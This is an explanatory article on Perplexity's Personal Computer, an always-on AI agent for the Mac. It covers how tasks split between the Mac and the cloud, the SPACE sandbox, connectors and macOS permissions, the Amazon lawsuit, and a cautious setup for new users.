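# Perplexity's Personal Computer: an always-on AI agent for the Mac

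## What Perplexity announced, and the products behind the name

Personal Computer is software from the AI search company Perplexity that gives an AI agent lasting access to the files and apps on a user's machine. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions with tools, such as opening files or sending email, to reach a user's goal. Perplexity announced the Mac version on March 11, 2026 and released it on April 16. A Windows version has followed, according to The Verge's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer turns Windows PCs into AI agents*.

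Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, founded the company with three others in 2022. Its best-known product is a search engine that composes an answer from current web pages and cites them. Perplexity has adapted a few openly available models for its own use, but for demanding work it relies largely on frontier models, the most capable AI models available. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build these models and normally run them in data centres. Perplexity mostly sells the software that connects and directs other companies' models.

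Perplexity announced Personal Computer in March at Ask 2026, its first developer conference, in San Francisco. Despite the product's name, Perplexity makes no hardware, The Next Web reported in *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026). The customer supplies a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, and leaves it switched on. The software links the files, apps and open sessions on that machine to Perplexity's cloud service. Perplexity called this an "always on, local merge with Perplexity Computer", a phrase Hall quoted in *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is a cloud-based AI agent running on Mac mini*.

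On the day of the announcement, Perplexity opened a waitlist but offered no download. Access required a Max subscription at $200 a month, which included 10,000 credits, the units Perplexity uses to meter the agent's cloud work. The April release kept that price, and a new Mac app in May made the software available to subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan.

Perplexity showed Personal Computer working in a video. heise online's *Perplexity builds "Personal Computer" based on Mac mini* describes an "Ask me anything" bar on the desktop where the user types a request. The agent compiles slides for a presentation, asking follow-up questions as it goes, and prepares an email to colleagues. One screen lists apps it can control, including Finder (the Mac's file browser), Messages, Slack and Notes. Perplexity picked these examples, so they are good evidence of what the company had in mind, but not of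 how often such tasks succeed. The company also promised approval prompts, an activity log and a kill switch.

### The parts of an agent

A chatbot returns text and leaves the user to act on it, but an agent needs a way to turn a model's output into actions. The usual method is a loop. The model requests a tool, for instance to read a file, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. The model then makes its next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the user has to step in. The prompts, tools and control software around the model are called the harness.

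Someone assembling an agent at home needs a model, a harness, an inference engine (the program that runs the model), a sandbox and some connectors. They have to find and connect these pieces separately, as Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* explains in its account of a later Perplexity product.

The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what code run by the agent can reach. Suppose a user asks for slides on last quarter's sales, and the agent writes a short program to total the figures. A bug in that program should damage only what the agent has put in the sandbox, not the user's other files.

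A connector is an authorised link between the agent and an online service such as Gmail or Slack. Once the user signs in and grants permission, the agent can read from the service, and write to it where the permission allows. The sandbox doesn't prevent mistakes made through a connector, such as emailing the slides to the wrong client, because it only confines the code that made the slides.

Perplexity's agent has one more part, the orchestrator, which is the model that plans a task, assigns the pieces and assembles the results. For the sales slides, it might have one model find competitors' prices and another draw charts. AppleInsider compared this to talking to a project manager, who delegates the work and comes back with the combined result. The orchestrator may even have new software written if the task seems to need it.

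### From the cloud to the Mac

Perplexity launched its orchestrator, Perplexity Computer, on February 25, 2026, two weeks before the conference and before the Mac software arrived. This cloud-based agent splits a goal into subtasks and gives them to different models. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, described how the company divided the work among 19 models at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the orchestration and coding. Google's Gemini did deep research, and two other Google models handled images and video. xAI's Grok took lightweight jobs where speed mattered, and ChatGPT 5.2 took wide searches and tasks that required recall over long texts.

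An obvious question, which The Next Web credits to Axios, is why anyone would pay $200 a month to a company without frontier models of its own when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell theirs directly. Perplexity's answer is that "the orchestration is the product" and "the model is a tool," as Srinivas told Goldman. In support, Perplexity cited its business customers' usage. In January 2025, 90% of their queries went to two models, but by December no single model had more than a quarter of the usage. The figures suggest that one supplier's models no longer cover what these customers do. But a subscriber would be paying for better results than the best single model gives, and the figures don't show that a mixture of models provides them.

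Perplexity Computer was designed to keep its work in the cloud. In February, Srinivas presented this as a safety advantage over OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, often with broad access to files, passwords and settings. He compared that approach to malware because it can easily damage data or expose sensitive information. Two weeks later, Perplexity announced Personal Computer, which gives an agent continuous access to a Mac's files and apps.

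This was a partial reversal. The March product's AI processing still took place on Perplexity's servers, and the company had promised controls over what the agent could do. But the February argument relied partly on the agent having no control over any personal device, which is no longer true on the Mac. Personal Computer is therefore better judged on its own controls than on the earlier case for staying in the cloud.

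AppleInsider illustrates what the March product added with the example of a user who wants to put a desktop folder of photographs on a website. Personal Computer lets the agent open the folder in place, examine the pictures, rename them and resize them for the web. The agent can also work with the Mac's own apps and with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Because the Mac stays on, the user can start these tasks from a phone.

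### A proxy that takes objectives

Srinivas offered two descriptions of the product, and both contain practical claims under the slogan.

Personal Computer has been described as a "digital proxy" that never sleeps, a phrase that The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Personal Computer" promises a tireless AI agent for $200 a month* traces to a post on X. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks*, the agent is meant to keep working on tasks in the background without a new instruction each time. It can also watch for triggers, so a user might have it draft a reply whenever a certain client writes.

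Perplexity's servers were already running in February, and Goldman described tasks that could run for hours or even months, so the new part of "never sleeps" was a Mac that stays on too. "Proxy" is a larger claim, because a proxy has authority to act for another person. An agent that works through the user's own accounts sends messages under the user's name, and the recipient may be unable to tell that an agent sent them. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity wants Mac mini to be your AI project manager [Now available]* compared the change to replacing a freelancer, who comes when called, with a full-time employee who is already at the desk in the morning. It also observed that few people give a new employee access to every file in the office in the first week.

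The other description came from the conference stage: "A traditional operating system takes instructions; an AI operating system takes objectives." This is a fairly accurate account of what the user does. The owner of the photographs can ask the agent for a website and let it work out the steps, instead of renaming, resizing and uploading the files one command at a time. As a description of the engineering, it is loose, because Personal Computer is an app that runs on top of macOS, which still manages the memory, files and permissions.

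Giving the agent an objective instead of instructions is convenient, but the user has to anticipate questions that instructions would have settled. For example, "Put these photos on a website" leaves open whether the agent may shrink the originals or only copies of them, and AppleInsider notes that it could alter the files without the user having specified the changes. To protect the originals, the user has to say "work on copies" as well as "make a website".

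### Why a small desktop that stays on

Personal Computer doesn't require a Mac mini, but Perplexity recommends one because it can run continuously, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026). A cloud service can't open a file on a machine that is asleep. A laptop sleeps when its owner closes the lid, and it sometimes has no internet connection while being carried. A desktop can stay awake and online, so a user can send it a task from elsewhere and come home to the result.

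The Mac doesn't have to be fast either, because Perplexity's servers do the intensive work. It mostly needs to be on, be online and have the right files. That favours a computer that is cheap to buy and unobtrusive to leave running. Apple (2026) sells the current Mac mini from $899, and advertises the more expensive M5 Pro version as "quiet, efficient, and ideal as an always-on desktop for AI agents". But people who want to run the AI model itself on the Mac need enough memory to hold it.

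Another advantage of a separate machine is that the owner can choose what goes on it. An agent on someone's main computer may be able to reach years of documents and messages, whereas a new Mac mini holds only the files and accounts its owner has added. This limits what a mistake can affect, but only partly, because an agent with a connector to a full mailbox can reach that mailbox from whichever Mac it runs on.

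OpenClaw's users were already doing most of this before Perplexity arrived. AppleInsider credits OpenClaw with setting off a run of Mac mini purchases in the months before the March announcement. These Macs often didn't run the AI model either. They served as an interface and stored files, while the model ran elsewhere and the owner talked to the agent through a messaging app. AppleInsider took Personal Computer to be a response to OpenClaw, which seems right. Perplexity kept the hobbyists' hardware and offered to spare people the setup, which Srinivas told Goldman "took our own engineers a long time" with OpenClaw.

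On Apple's second-quarter earnings call, its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, named Perplexity as a developer that had chosen the Mac for AI assistants. 9to5Mac connected the remark to Mac mini shortages in several countries, which it attributed to agent software such as Personal Computer. Perplexity probably contributed little to the shortages, because its product had only just launched, to people paying $200 a month. MacRumors also reported, on the same page as *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026), that a worldwide memory shortage had led Apple to withdraw some models from sale. Still, by August Apple's hardware chief, Johny Srouji, was calling the Mac mini "an always-on agentic device".

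### Which "Computer" is which

Perplexity has since attached the word "computer", or something close to it, to several more releases, and news reports often shorten them all to "Computer". Perplexity Computer, Personal Computer and Portable Computer are products. Hybrid compute and local mode are ways of running a task in the Mac app. (Teammates, the subject of Sugue (2026), in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*, is a separate web feature for handing an agent a continuing role.) In order of date:

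- February 25, 2026: Perplexity Computer, the cloud-based agent that divides a goal among different models.
- March 11, 2026: Personal Computer, the extension that gives Perplexity Computer access to the files and apps on a user's Mac. It shipped on April 16.
- August 25, 2026: Portable Computer, an agent that Perplexity made with the chip company Nvidia to run on the user's own hardware. TechSpot lists Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop and Linux PCs with suitable Nvidia graphics cards as the machines it supported at launch. It is not a Mac product.
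- September 1, 2026: hybrid compute, in which cloud models run a task and a local model, meaning a smaller one on the user's Mac, handles the sensitive steps. A task starts in the cloud, as Hall explains in *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*.
- October 20, 2026: local mode, in which both the model and the agent run on the Mac, with or without an internet connection. Voorhees (2026), in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*, describes it as hybrid compute flipped around: the task starts on the Mac, and turns to cloud models only with the user's permission.

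## How a task runs between the Mac and Perplexity's servers

Hybrid compute and local mode both modify the arrangement Personal Computer shipped with in April. In that arrangement, the user's files, apps and logged-in sessions are on the Mac, while planning, reasoning and most of the heavy computing happen on remote servers. MacTech's *Personal Computer now available to all users on macOS* (2026) quotes Beejoli Shah of Perplexity, who described the product as giving "that cloud agent access to the local environment where work happens".

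Perplexity says it does the heavy work remotely to spare the Mac's resources, though frontier models would have to run remotely anyway. Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac* describes the product as taking Perplexity Computer "local", which is partly right because the agent acts on the Mac. But it reasons remotely, so anything it reasons about must first leave the Mac.

### The to-do list, step by step

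At the April release, Perplexity suggested that users ask the agent to complete their to-do lists. The company says the agent reads the list in Notes, works out how to complete each task, and then uses local files, iMessage, email, connected apps and the open web to do it. Suppose the list has four tasks: send the landlord the signed lease, ask Tom whether Saturday still suits him, compare three quotes for a new boiler, and renew a parking permit.

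1. The request. With Notes open, the user presses both Command keys and types "do my to-do list". The Mac app can see which app is active, so it can tell which list the user means. Very little computing happens at this point. The app sends the request and the text of the note to Perplexity's servers.

2. The plan. On the servers, the orchestrator breaks the list into subtasks and puts them in order. It has to find the three quotes before it can compare them, whereas the message to Tom can go out at any time. No files need to move yet. Perplexity added plan previews in May, according to Karo (2026), in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, so the user can look over the plan before paying for the work.

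3. The choice of models. The orchestrator picks a model for each subtask, again on the servers. A fast model can word the message to Tom, and a stronger one can go through the quotes. Each model receives the text for its own subtask, so pieces of the user's data may go to several of them.

4. The subagents. A subagent is a model working on one subtask, with its own instructions and tools, that reports back when it finishes. Here one might look for the lease while another researches boilers. They run in the cloud at the same time. A subagent can also start subagents of its own, as the security company Adversa AI notes in *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*.

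5. The reads. The lease and one of the quotes are on the Mac, where a subagent in the cloud can't open them directly. It asks the Mac app to search the folders, and the app sends back what it finds. The search happens on the Mac, but the model that reads the quote is on a server, so the contents have to go there. The other two quotes are in Gmail. With a connector, Perplexity's servers can fetch them from Google without involving the Mac.

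6. The cloud sandbox. To compare the quotes, the agent writes a short program that lines up the prices and warranties, and runs it in a sandbox on Perplexity's servers. Copies of the quotes go in and a spreadsheet comes out.

7. The writes. The app saves the spreadsheet on the Mac and sends Tom the question through Messages. The lease goes to the landlord through the Gmail connector, so the Mac's only part in that email was to supply the file. For the parking permit, the agent operates the council's website in Comet. The user may have to approve some of these actions first.

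8. The result. The orchestrator collects the subagents' reports on the servers and sends the app a summary, including anything it couldn't finish. The Mac now has a new spreadsheet and a sent message.

By the end, a note, a lease, three quotes and pictures of a council account have all reached Perplexity's servers, although the user would probably say that the job happened on the Mac. (Hybrid compute later let a local model take over some of the sensitive steps.)

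Much of this traffic can be inferred from where the models are. There is better evidence for Comet, because a federal appeals court examined how it works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the court's account. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads web pages like any other browser. Its built-in agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact the shop's servers directly, according to a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others. The judges found that description consistent with what both sides had told them.

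### Changing models and dividing work

In February the orchestrator was Claude Opus 4.6. On May 4 Perplexity replaced Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 as the default, which by Karo's count made GPT-5.5 the third orchestrator in 68 days. Part of the appeal is that subscribers get new models without changing products, but a task that worked in April could run on a different model in May and go wrong in a different way. The results of a weekly job are therefore worth checking again after such a change. After nine months of near-daily use, Karo gave automation and recurring work 7 out of 10 and commented that runs need checking.

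Since September 17, users have also been able to choose how much effort the agent puts into a task, from Light to Ultra. In November, Karo found the slider for this setting in the phone app but not in the desktop apps.

Subagents can work in parallel, but the orchestrator has to brief each one and reconcile what they return, which adds delay and overhead. *Perplexity Computer*, a set of research notes, concludes that using them makes sense only for tasks on which a single agent would score well below 45%, a figure best treated as a rule of thumb. The boiler comparison might qualify, since it involves several documents and some research, but asking Tom about Saturday doesn't require multiple agents.

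### Connectors, Mac apps and Comet

In the example, the agent reached Gmail through a connector, Messages through the Mac's own app, and the council through Comet. These are its three ways of using a service, and they differ in where the action happens and what has to be switched on.

Perplexity offers more than 400 connectors, according to HotHardware's *Perplexity's Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users*. When the user authorises one, the connected service issues a token, a digital pass that allows specified actions without revealing the password. Adversa AI reports that Perplexity stores these tokens on its servers. Those servers communicate with the service directly, so a connector can work while the Mac is off. A connector also lets the agent request a particular email or calendar entry without finding it on a screen. It is usually the most dependable choice for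 a service that has one.

The agent uses native Mac apps for things that exist only on the Mac, such as iMessage, which Apple doesn't offer as a web service, or that the user has set up only there. AppleInsider's *Personal Computer from Perplexity can make a Mac an always-on AI operator* lists Mail, Calendar and Messages among the apps the agent can use, and says it can search folders and rename or modify files. The agent does this with permissions the user grants in macOS. Times of AI names two of them: Accessibility, which lets one app operate others, and Full Disk Access, which lets it read files across the Mac.

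Comet handles web-based tools that have no connector, according to MacRumors. A small council's permit page, for example, is unlikely ever to get one. In Comet, the agent can use sites where the user is already logged in, much as a person would. This makes Comet the most widely applicable of the three and probably the most fragile, since a redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can prevent the agent from finding the button it needs.

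The system also has a cloud browser, separate from Comet on the Mac. Adversa AI cites an independent researcher who reverse-engineered the system and found three components: Perplexity's backend, a Linux sandbox and this cloud browser. Looking up boiler reviews could happen in the cloud browser, since it doesn't require the user's Mac or logins.

The agent may be able to access the same account in more than one way. It could reach a Gmail inbox through the Gmail connector, through Apple's Mail app, or by opening Gmail in Comet. Disconnecting the Gmail connector therefore closes only one of these routes. Shutting down the Mac does not revoke the connector's permission.

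### What the sandbox isolates

On July 15, 2026, Perplexity moved all of the agent's cloud sessions to a new sandbox, SPACE (Sandboxed Platform for Agentic Code Execution). Each task runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and uses little memory. The microVM has its own kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls access to memory, storage and devices. Containers, a common and faster alternative, share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program in one container interfere with others.

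The microVMs use Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon Web Services. AWS (2026) says Firecracker powers more than 15 trillion function calls a month on Lambda, its service for running short programs. That is good evidence that Firecracker works well, but it doesn't show how well Perplexity has built the rest of the system.

*Perplexity unveils SPACE, a secure sandbox platform for AI agents* describes three layers. A control plane creates a sandbox when a task needs one and destroys it afterwards. Services outside the sandbox hold the user's credentials and restrict which internet addresses the code can contact. The innermost layer is the microVM, where the agent's code runs. If the boiler program needs something from a Google account, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to the outgoing request. The program never receives the credential, so a bug in the program can't reveal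 it.

Outsiders have checked some of this. Adversa AI gave the agent's execution isolation full marks, citing an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits and a researcher who found no credentials inside the sandbox. But the newest dated source in Adversa AI's profile is from May, so these checks probably concern the system that SPACE replaced.

SPACE protects the user's Mac and other customers from the code that the agent runs. But it can't stop the agent from deleting a folder through the Mac app, because the deletion happens on the Mac, outside the microVM, with the permissions the user gave the app. SPACE also doesn't prevent the agent from computing a wrong total in the cloud and saving it over a correct spreadsheet on the Mac.

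Perplexity's description of the Mac version can make this unclear. The company says that the agent creates files in a secure sandbox and that its actions are auditable and reversible. A user can probably undo a file rename but can't undo an email that the landlord has already read.

thesythesis.ai, in *The Sandbox*, raised a related objection soon after the February launch: a sandbox can't answer the question of who approved an action. The point has more force on the Mac, where the agent can reach more of the user's own things. Somebody still has to decide whether Tom should get the message.

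The sandbox runs in Perplexity's cloud, so it also doesn't shield the user's data from Perplexity. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) reports that users can supply their own encryption keys, and that new sandboxes can't read the stored data once a user revokes the key. This gives users some control over stored copies, but the agent still has to read a document to work on it.

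### What "always on" adds

Besides reacting to triggers, the agent can run tasks on a schedule, according to SiliconANGLE, and it can monitor data for changes over hours, days or months. The user could have it go through the to-do list every Friday afternoon, or compare the boiler quotes when the third one arrives.

Whether a task can start without the Mac depends on where its trigger is. A new email in Gmail can start a task through a connector, and the cloud can do the first part of the work without the Mac. Perplexity's servers can't detect a new file in the Downloads folder unless the Mac is awake to report it. Teammates, the web feature for giving an agent a continuing role, avoids this dependence for work that needs nothing from the user's Mac. *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that each Teammate has its own desktop and browser.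 Sugue gives monitoring bug reports and tracking metrics as examples of such roles, and an always-on Mac mini adds little for jobs like these.

SPACE saves a session's working memory and files as often as every minute and can keep them for up to a week, so a long task can survive interruptions. The user can leave the boiler comparison on Monday and return to it on Thursday, even if Perplexity has destroyed the original microVM, because a new one can start from the saved copy.

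The agent also has a separate memory that carries preferences and project details from one session into later, unrelated tasks. Once it has learned which address the landlord uses, for example, it doesn't need to ask again next month. Wrong details carry over just as easily. Adversa AI found no documented check on the accuracy of what goes into this memory, so it would be sensible to correct the agent explicitly after the landlord changes address.

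A user can control the agent remotely from an iPhone. If they ask for the signed lease while away from home, the request goes through Perplexity's servers to the Mac, which supplies the file. AppleInsider says that sensitive actions in such a task require two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. Karo points out that the phone app can also run the agent entirely in the cloud. That is enough for research, but a cloud-only task won't find a lease stored only on the Mac.

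### What stops a task

When the Mac is asleep, steps that need its files, its apps or Comet can't run. The cloud steps can continue, so the agent might finish researching boilers but be unable to save the spreadsheet. Whether the agent then waits, tries again or gives up matters for a job scheduled at three in the morning. An owner can test this by scheduling a task that reads a harmless file, putting the Mac to sleep, and checking the result the next day.

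Losing the internet connection has a similar effect on the Mac's steps. In the original mode, it also prevents the user from starting anything new, because the orchestrator runs on Perplexity's servers. Perplexity introduced local mode to address this. A saved session protects the work already done in the cloud, but it may not show whether the message to Tom went out just before the connection dropped, so it is worth checking Messages before telling the agent to try again.

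Expired logins are likely to be the most common nuisance. A connector stops working if the user or the service revokes its token, and a website open in Comet may require the password again or a code from the user's phone. A task on an unattended Mac mini can therefore be stuck at a sign-in page all weekend, even though the computer is awake and online.

Some companies don't want any agents on their websites, and Amazon has taken Perplexity to court over its agent. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction (a temporary court order) that kept Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order on August 4.

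The ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Comet's agent is a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon. Amazon had argued that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had compared the agent to an efficient human shopper. The court didn't resolve that comparison, and held only that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions doesn't by itself count as entering Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason.

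This reasoning depends on Comet running on the user's own machine. It may not apply to the agent's cloud browser, where a computer controlled by Perplexity would load the page.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the case continues. Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that Amazon says server evidence contradicts.

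No injunction currently forbids Comet's agent from shopping on Amazon for its users, but Amazon can still try to block agents by technical means. That same weekend it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". That wording is relevant to Comet's users too, because the appeals court decided that the user is the one visiting Amazon, and the user has accepted Amazon's conditions. Anyone planning to have the agent reorder household supplies every month would be wise to have another way to buy them, and to weigh the convenience against a possible dispute with Amazon over the account.

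## Getting the app, choosing a Mac and granting access

Few people could use Personal Computer in its first two months. In March, Perplexity offered only a waitlist. It sent early-access invitations at the start of April, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity released Personal Computer to all Max subscribers* (2026), and released the software on April 16. Hall (2026), in *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI assistant feature launches on Mac for subscribers*, described the release as open to all Max subscribers and everyone on the waitlist. MacRumors reported that it was for Max subscribers, with people on the waitlist getting access first. Pro subscribers still had only Perplexity Computer on the web.

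On May 7, Perplexity released a new Mac app and extended the agent to Pro and Enterprise subscribers. Anyone with a Mac could download the app and use it for searches, conversations and dictation, but the agent inside it required a paid plan. Some outlets wrongly reported that the agent was open to everyone with a Mac, as in Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users*. HotHardware ran a similar headline, though its article mentioned the paid plan. Perplexity itself announced that week that Personal Computer was "now available on Mac for everyone", as reproduced in Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026).

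In late 2026, the agent still requires a Pro, Max or Enterprise subscription. All three plans include hybrid compute and local mode for Macs with enough memory. Since September, Perplexity has let some non-paying users in the US try Perplexity Computer on the web for a limited number of turns. The trial won't show how the agent behaves on a Mac, but it lets users judge the quality of its research and documents.

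### Choosing a Mac

The April app and the May app that replaced it both run on any Mac with macOS 14 Sonoma or later. An old laptop may well be fast enough, but its version of macOS is a greater concern. Apple usually issues security fixes for only the three most recent versions, and now that macOS 27 is out, Sonoma is probably not one of them. A Mac that is always online and signed in to several accounts should run a version that Apple still patches.

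The cheapest option is the Mac someone already uses. It already has the files and logins the agent needs, so the agent can be useful within minutes, but this also means the option exposes the most data. AppleInsider warned that continuous access lets the agent change data across several apps without the user stepping in at every stage. The agent is unavailable whenever the Mac is asleep, and it may get in the user's way when it operates an app on the screen.

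A dedicated Mac mini is available for more of the day but needs some preparation. According to Apple's *Mac mini* product page, Mac desktops automatically sleep when the display is off, and a Mac mini that runs an agent may have no display. The owner has to turn on the option in the Energy settings that prevents this. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, a Mac with FileVault disk encryption switched on also needs a password before it finishes restarting, so even a brief power cut could stop the agent until someone enters it. Most owners would probably do best to accept this, because FileVault protects the files if somebody steals the machine.

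A separate Mac also limits how much the agent can reach, but the owner can easily lose this advantage during setup. If they sign in to their usual Apple Account and accept the suggested options, their iCloud files, messages and saved passwords may soon be on the new Mac too, which would expose nearly as much as using their existing computer.

Apple announced the current M6 Mac mini on August 25. On the product page, Apple suggests Personal Computer as a tool for creating AI agents, and Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* reported that Apple had highlighted it as a use for the new machine. The endorsement was mild, since Apple also recommends OpenClaw and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, on the same page.

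The M6 Mac mini raised the entry price of a dedicated Mac by $300 (Kantra, 2026, *Apple's new Mac mini is here*). Its extra speed makes little difference when the AI models run in the cloud, so an older Mac mini is still a sensible choice for the original mode. Memory matters more to anyone who may later want to run models on the Mac. In May, Apple had stopped selling Mac minis with 32GB and 64GB. The M6 version comes with 16GB, and Apple offers it with up to 32GB, which is enough for hybrid compute but below the 36GB Perplexity recommends for local mode. Meeting that recommendation takes the M5 Pro version, which goes up to 64GB. Buyers have to choose how much memory they want at purchase because they can't add more later.

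For most people, it makes sense to try the agent first in a separate user account on a Mac they already own. A Mac mini is worth considering once they regularly need the agent to work with local files while their own Mac is asleep.

### Setting up the app

1. Download the app from Perplexity's website. iClarified (2026) noted in its report on the new app that it was not in the App Store. The Mac's Privacy & Security settings must therefore allow apps from identified developers as well as from the App Store. It is safest to go straight to Perplexity's site, because a fake version of an app that asks for this much access would make effective malware.

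2. Sign in with the account that has the subscription. Since July, the Mac app has been able to switch between accounts, each with its own history, settings and connected apps. Someone with a work account and a personal one should check which is active before starting a task. New installations also offer help with setting up hybrid compute or local mode, which a first trial with harmless files doesn't need.

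3. Decide on the macOS permissions. Perplexity's instructions include the Accessibility permission, through which the agent controls the Mac, according to heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable*. macOS displays an alert when an app wants this access, and the user can click Deny and change the setting later.

4. Choose the folders the agent may use. One is enough to begin with.

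5. Add connectors. Each one takes the user to a sign-in page for the service, where it is worth reading what the connector may do before agreeing. In November, Perplexity added plugins that install several connectors together, along with reusable instructions for the agent. Adding connectors singly makes it easier to keep track of what the agent can reach.

6. Try the shortcut. Pressing both Command keys opens what Perplexity calls the Command Bar, as Hall, in *Perplexity AI app introduces ‘all-new native Mac experience’ for Personal Computer*, explains. The user can type or speak a request there. "List the files in my test folder" is a good first one, since it shows whether the folder access works and changes nothing.

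7. Pair an iPhone, if remote control is useful. This requires the latest iOS update, according to eWeek's *Perplexity Launches ‘Personal Computer’ AI Assistant for Mac Users*.

heise online called the phone connection "likely the most dangerous step", because it understood Perplexity to want access to the phone for things like confirming two-factor authentication. Perplexity's own description is that a task started on an iPhone can operate on the Mac "using 2FA". This sounds more like a check on the person giving the instruction than permission for the agent to collect login codes. But the agent might be able to see such codes in another way. Many people have their iPhone forward text messages to their Mac, and an agent that can read Messages could then read any login codes that arrive by text. It is best to turn off text message forwarding to the agent's Mac.

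### What each permission allows

macOS has separate permissions for files, for controlling other apps and for seeing the screen. The table sets out the ones most relevant to Personal Computer, based on the descriptions in Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac*. Perplexity's app may not request all of them, and some requests may appear only when a task first needs them. The right-hand column follows from how macOS works, so the app may report a failure differently or find another way to do the job.

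| Permission | What the agent can do with it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and Folders | Open and change files in places such as Desktop, Documents and Downloads | Sorting the Downloads folder or editing a document on the Desktop |
| Full Disk Access | Read files across the Mac, including stored data from Mail, Messages and Safari, and Time Machine backups | Searching old messages or emails through the files where the Mac keeps them |
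| Accessibility | Control the Mac, for example by clicking buttons and typing in other apps | Operating an app that has no other means of control |
| Automation | Send commands to a particular app, such as asking Notes for the text of a note | Getting information from that app, or acting in it, by direct command |
| Screen & System Audio Recording | See what is on the screen | Reading a window that the agent can only understand from a picture |
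| Calendars, Contacts and Reminders | Use the entries stored on the Mac | Checking an appointment in the Mac's own calendar, though a calendar connector would still work |
| Microphone | Hear spoken requests | Voice commands, though typing still works |

The Accessibility and Full Disk Access permissions deserve the most thought. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that granting Accessibility also gives an app access to "your contacts, calendar, and other information". Refusing the Calendars permission therefore offers little protection if the agent can open the Calendar app and read the entries there.

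The Automation permission is narrower because macOS asks about each app separately, so a user can let the agent control Notes but not Mail. Approving an app still gives the agent access to that app's data and documents, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) points out.

The choice of folders in Perplexity's app is separate from the macOS permissions, and the two can easily conflict. If a user grants Full Disk Access but connects only a folder called Invoices, macOS will let the app read almost everything the user can. Only Perplexity's software then keeps the agent to Invoices. Without Full Disk Access, macOS would at least ask before the app could open Documents or Downloads.

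macOS doesn't protect every folder. The Eclectic Light Company's list of protected places includes Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive and external drives, but not a folder that someone has created directly in their home folder, next to Documents. An app from outside the App Store can often read such a folder without a permission prompt, so a folder named "Private" there may have less protection than an ordinary one on the Desktop.

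### A cautious first setup

A separate macOS user account avoids much of this, because macOS normally prevents one user from opening another's documents. It should be a standard account, not an administrator's. Apple's *If you can’t access a document, a folder or an app* notes that an administrator can control permissions for the other users of a Mac. A standard user also needs an administrator's password to turn on Accessibility or Full Disk Access, which gives the owner a chance to reconsider. The new account should stay signed out of the owner's Apple Account so that the owner's messages, photos and iCloud files don't sync to it.

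Inside that account, the owner can create one folder for copies of files they wouldn't mind losing or making public. The macOS Shared folder is a convenient way to move these copies between accounts. Full Disk Access should stay off, and so should Accessibility unless the app won't run without it. Even then, the account holds little for the agent to reach.

The first few tasks don't need connectors. A calendar is a reasonable one to add next, with its actions set to "Always ask", an option Perplexity introduced in August. The owner's main mailbox is better left until much later. It holds years of correspondence and receives password reset links for other services, so access to it can lead to access to other accounts. Someone who wants help with bills could create a new email address for the agent and forward the bills there.

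In a first setup, it is safer for the owner to log in to the one or two websites the agent needs than to connect a password manager. It is also safer to decline if Comet offers to save the passwords or asks for access to passkeys (a replacement for passwords that the Mac can store). There is a reasonable case for connecting a password manager, because it can reduce the risk of the model leaking a password. Perplexity's partnership with 1Password lets the agent work in password-protected services without showing the passwords to the model, according to 9to5Mac's *Following Apple shoutout, Perplexity elaborates on Mac-native ‘Personal Computer’ platform* (2026). But once inside an account, the agent could still order the wrong item or cancel the wrong booking.

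With this setup, the agent can't do much of what Perplexity advertises. Of the four tasks on the earlier to-do list, it could compare the boiler quotes if the owner had copied all three into its folder, and renew the parking permit if the owner first logged in to the council's website. It couldn't message Tom, because the account has no iMessage, and it could draft an email to the landlord but not send it. Some people will spend longer copying files and sending the results than they would doing the job without an agent.

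If the agent has its own account on an everyday Mac, the owner can leave that account logged in and switch back to their own, but tasks that involve clicking on the screen may fail while another account is in use. On a dedicated Mac mini, the agent's account can be the only one logged in, which avoids this problem.

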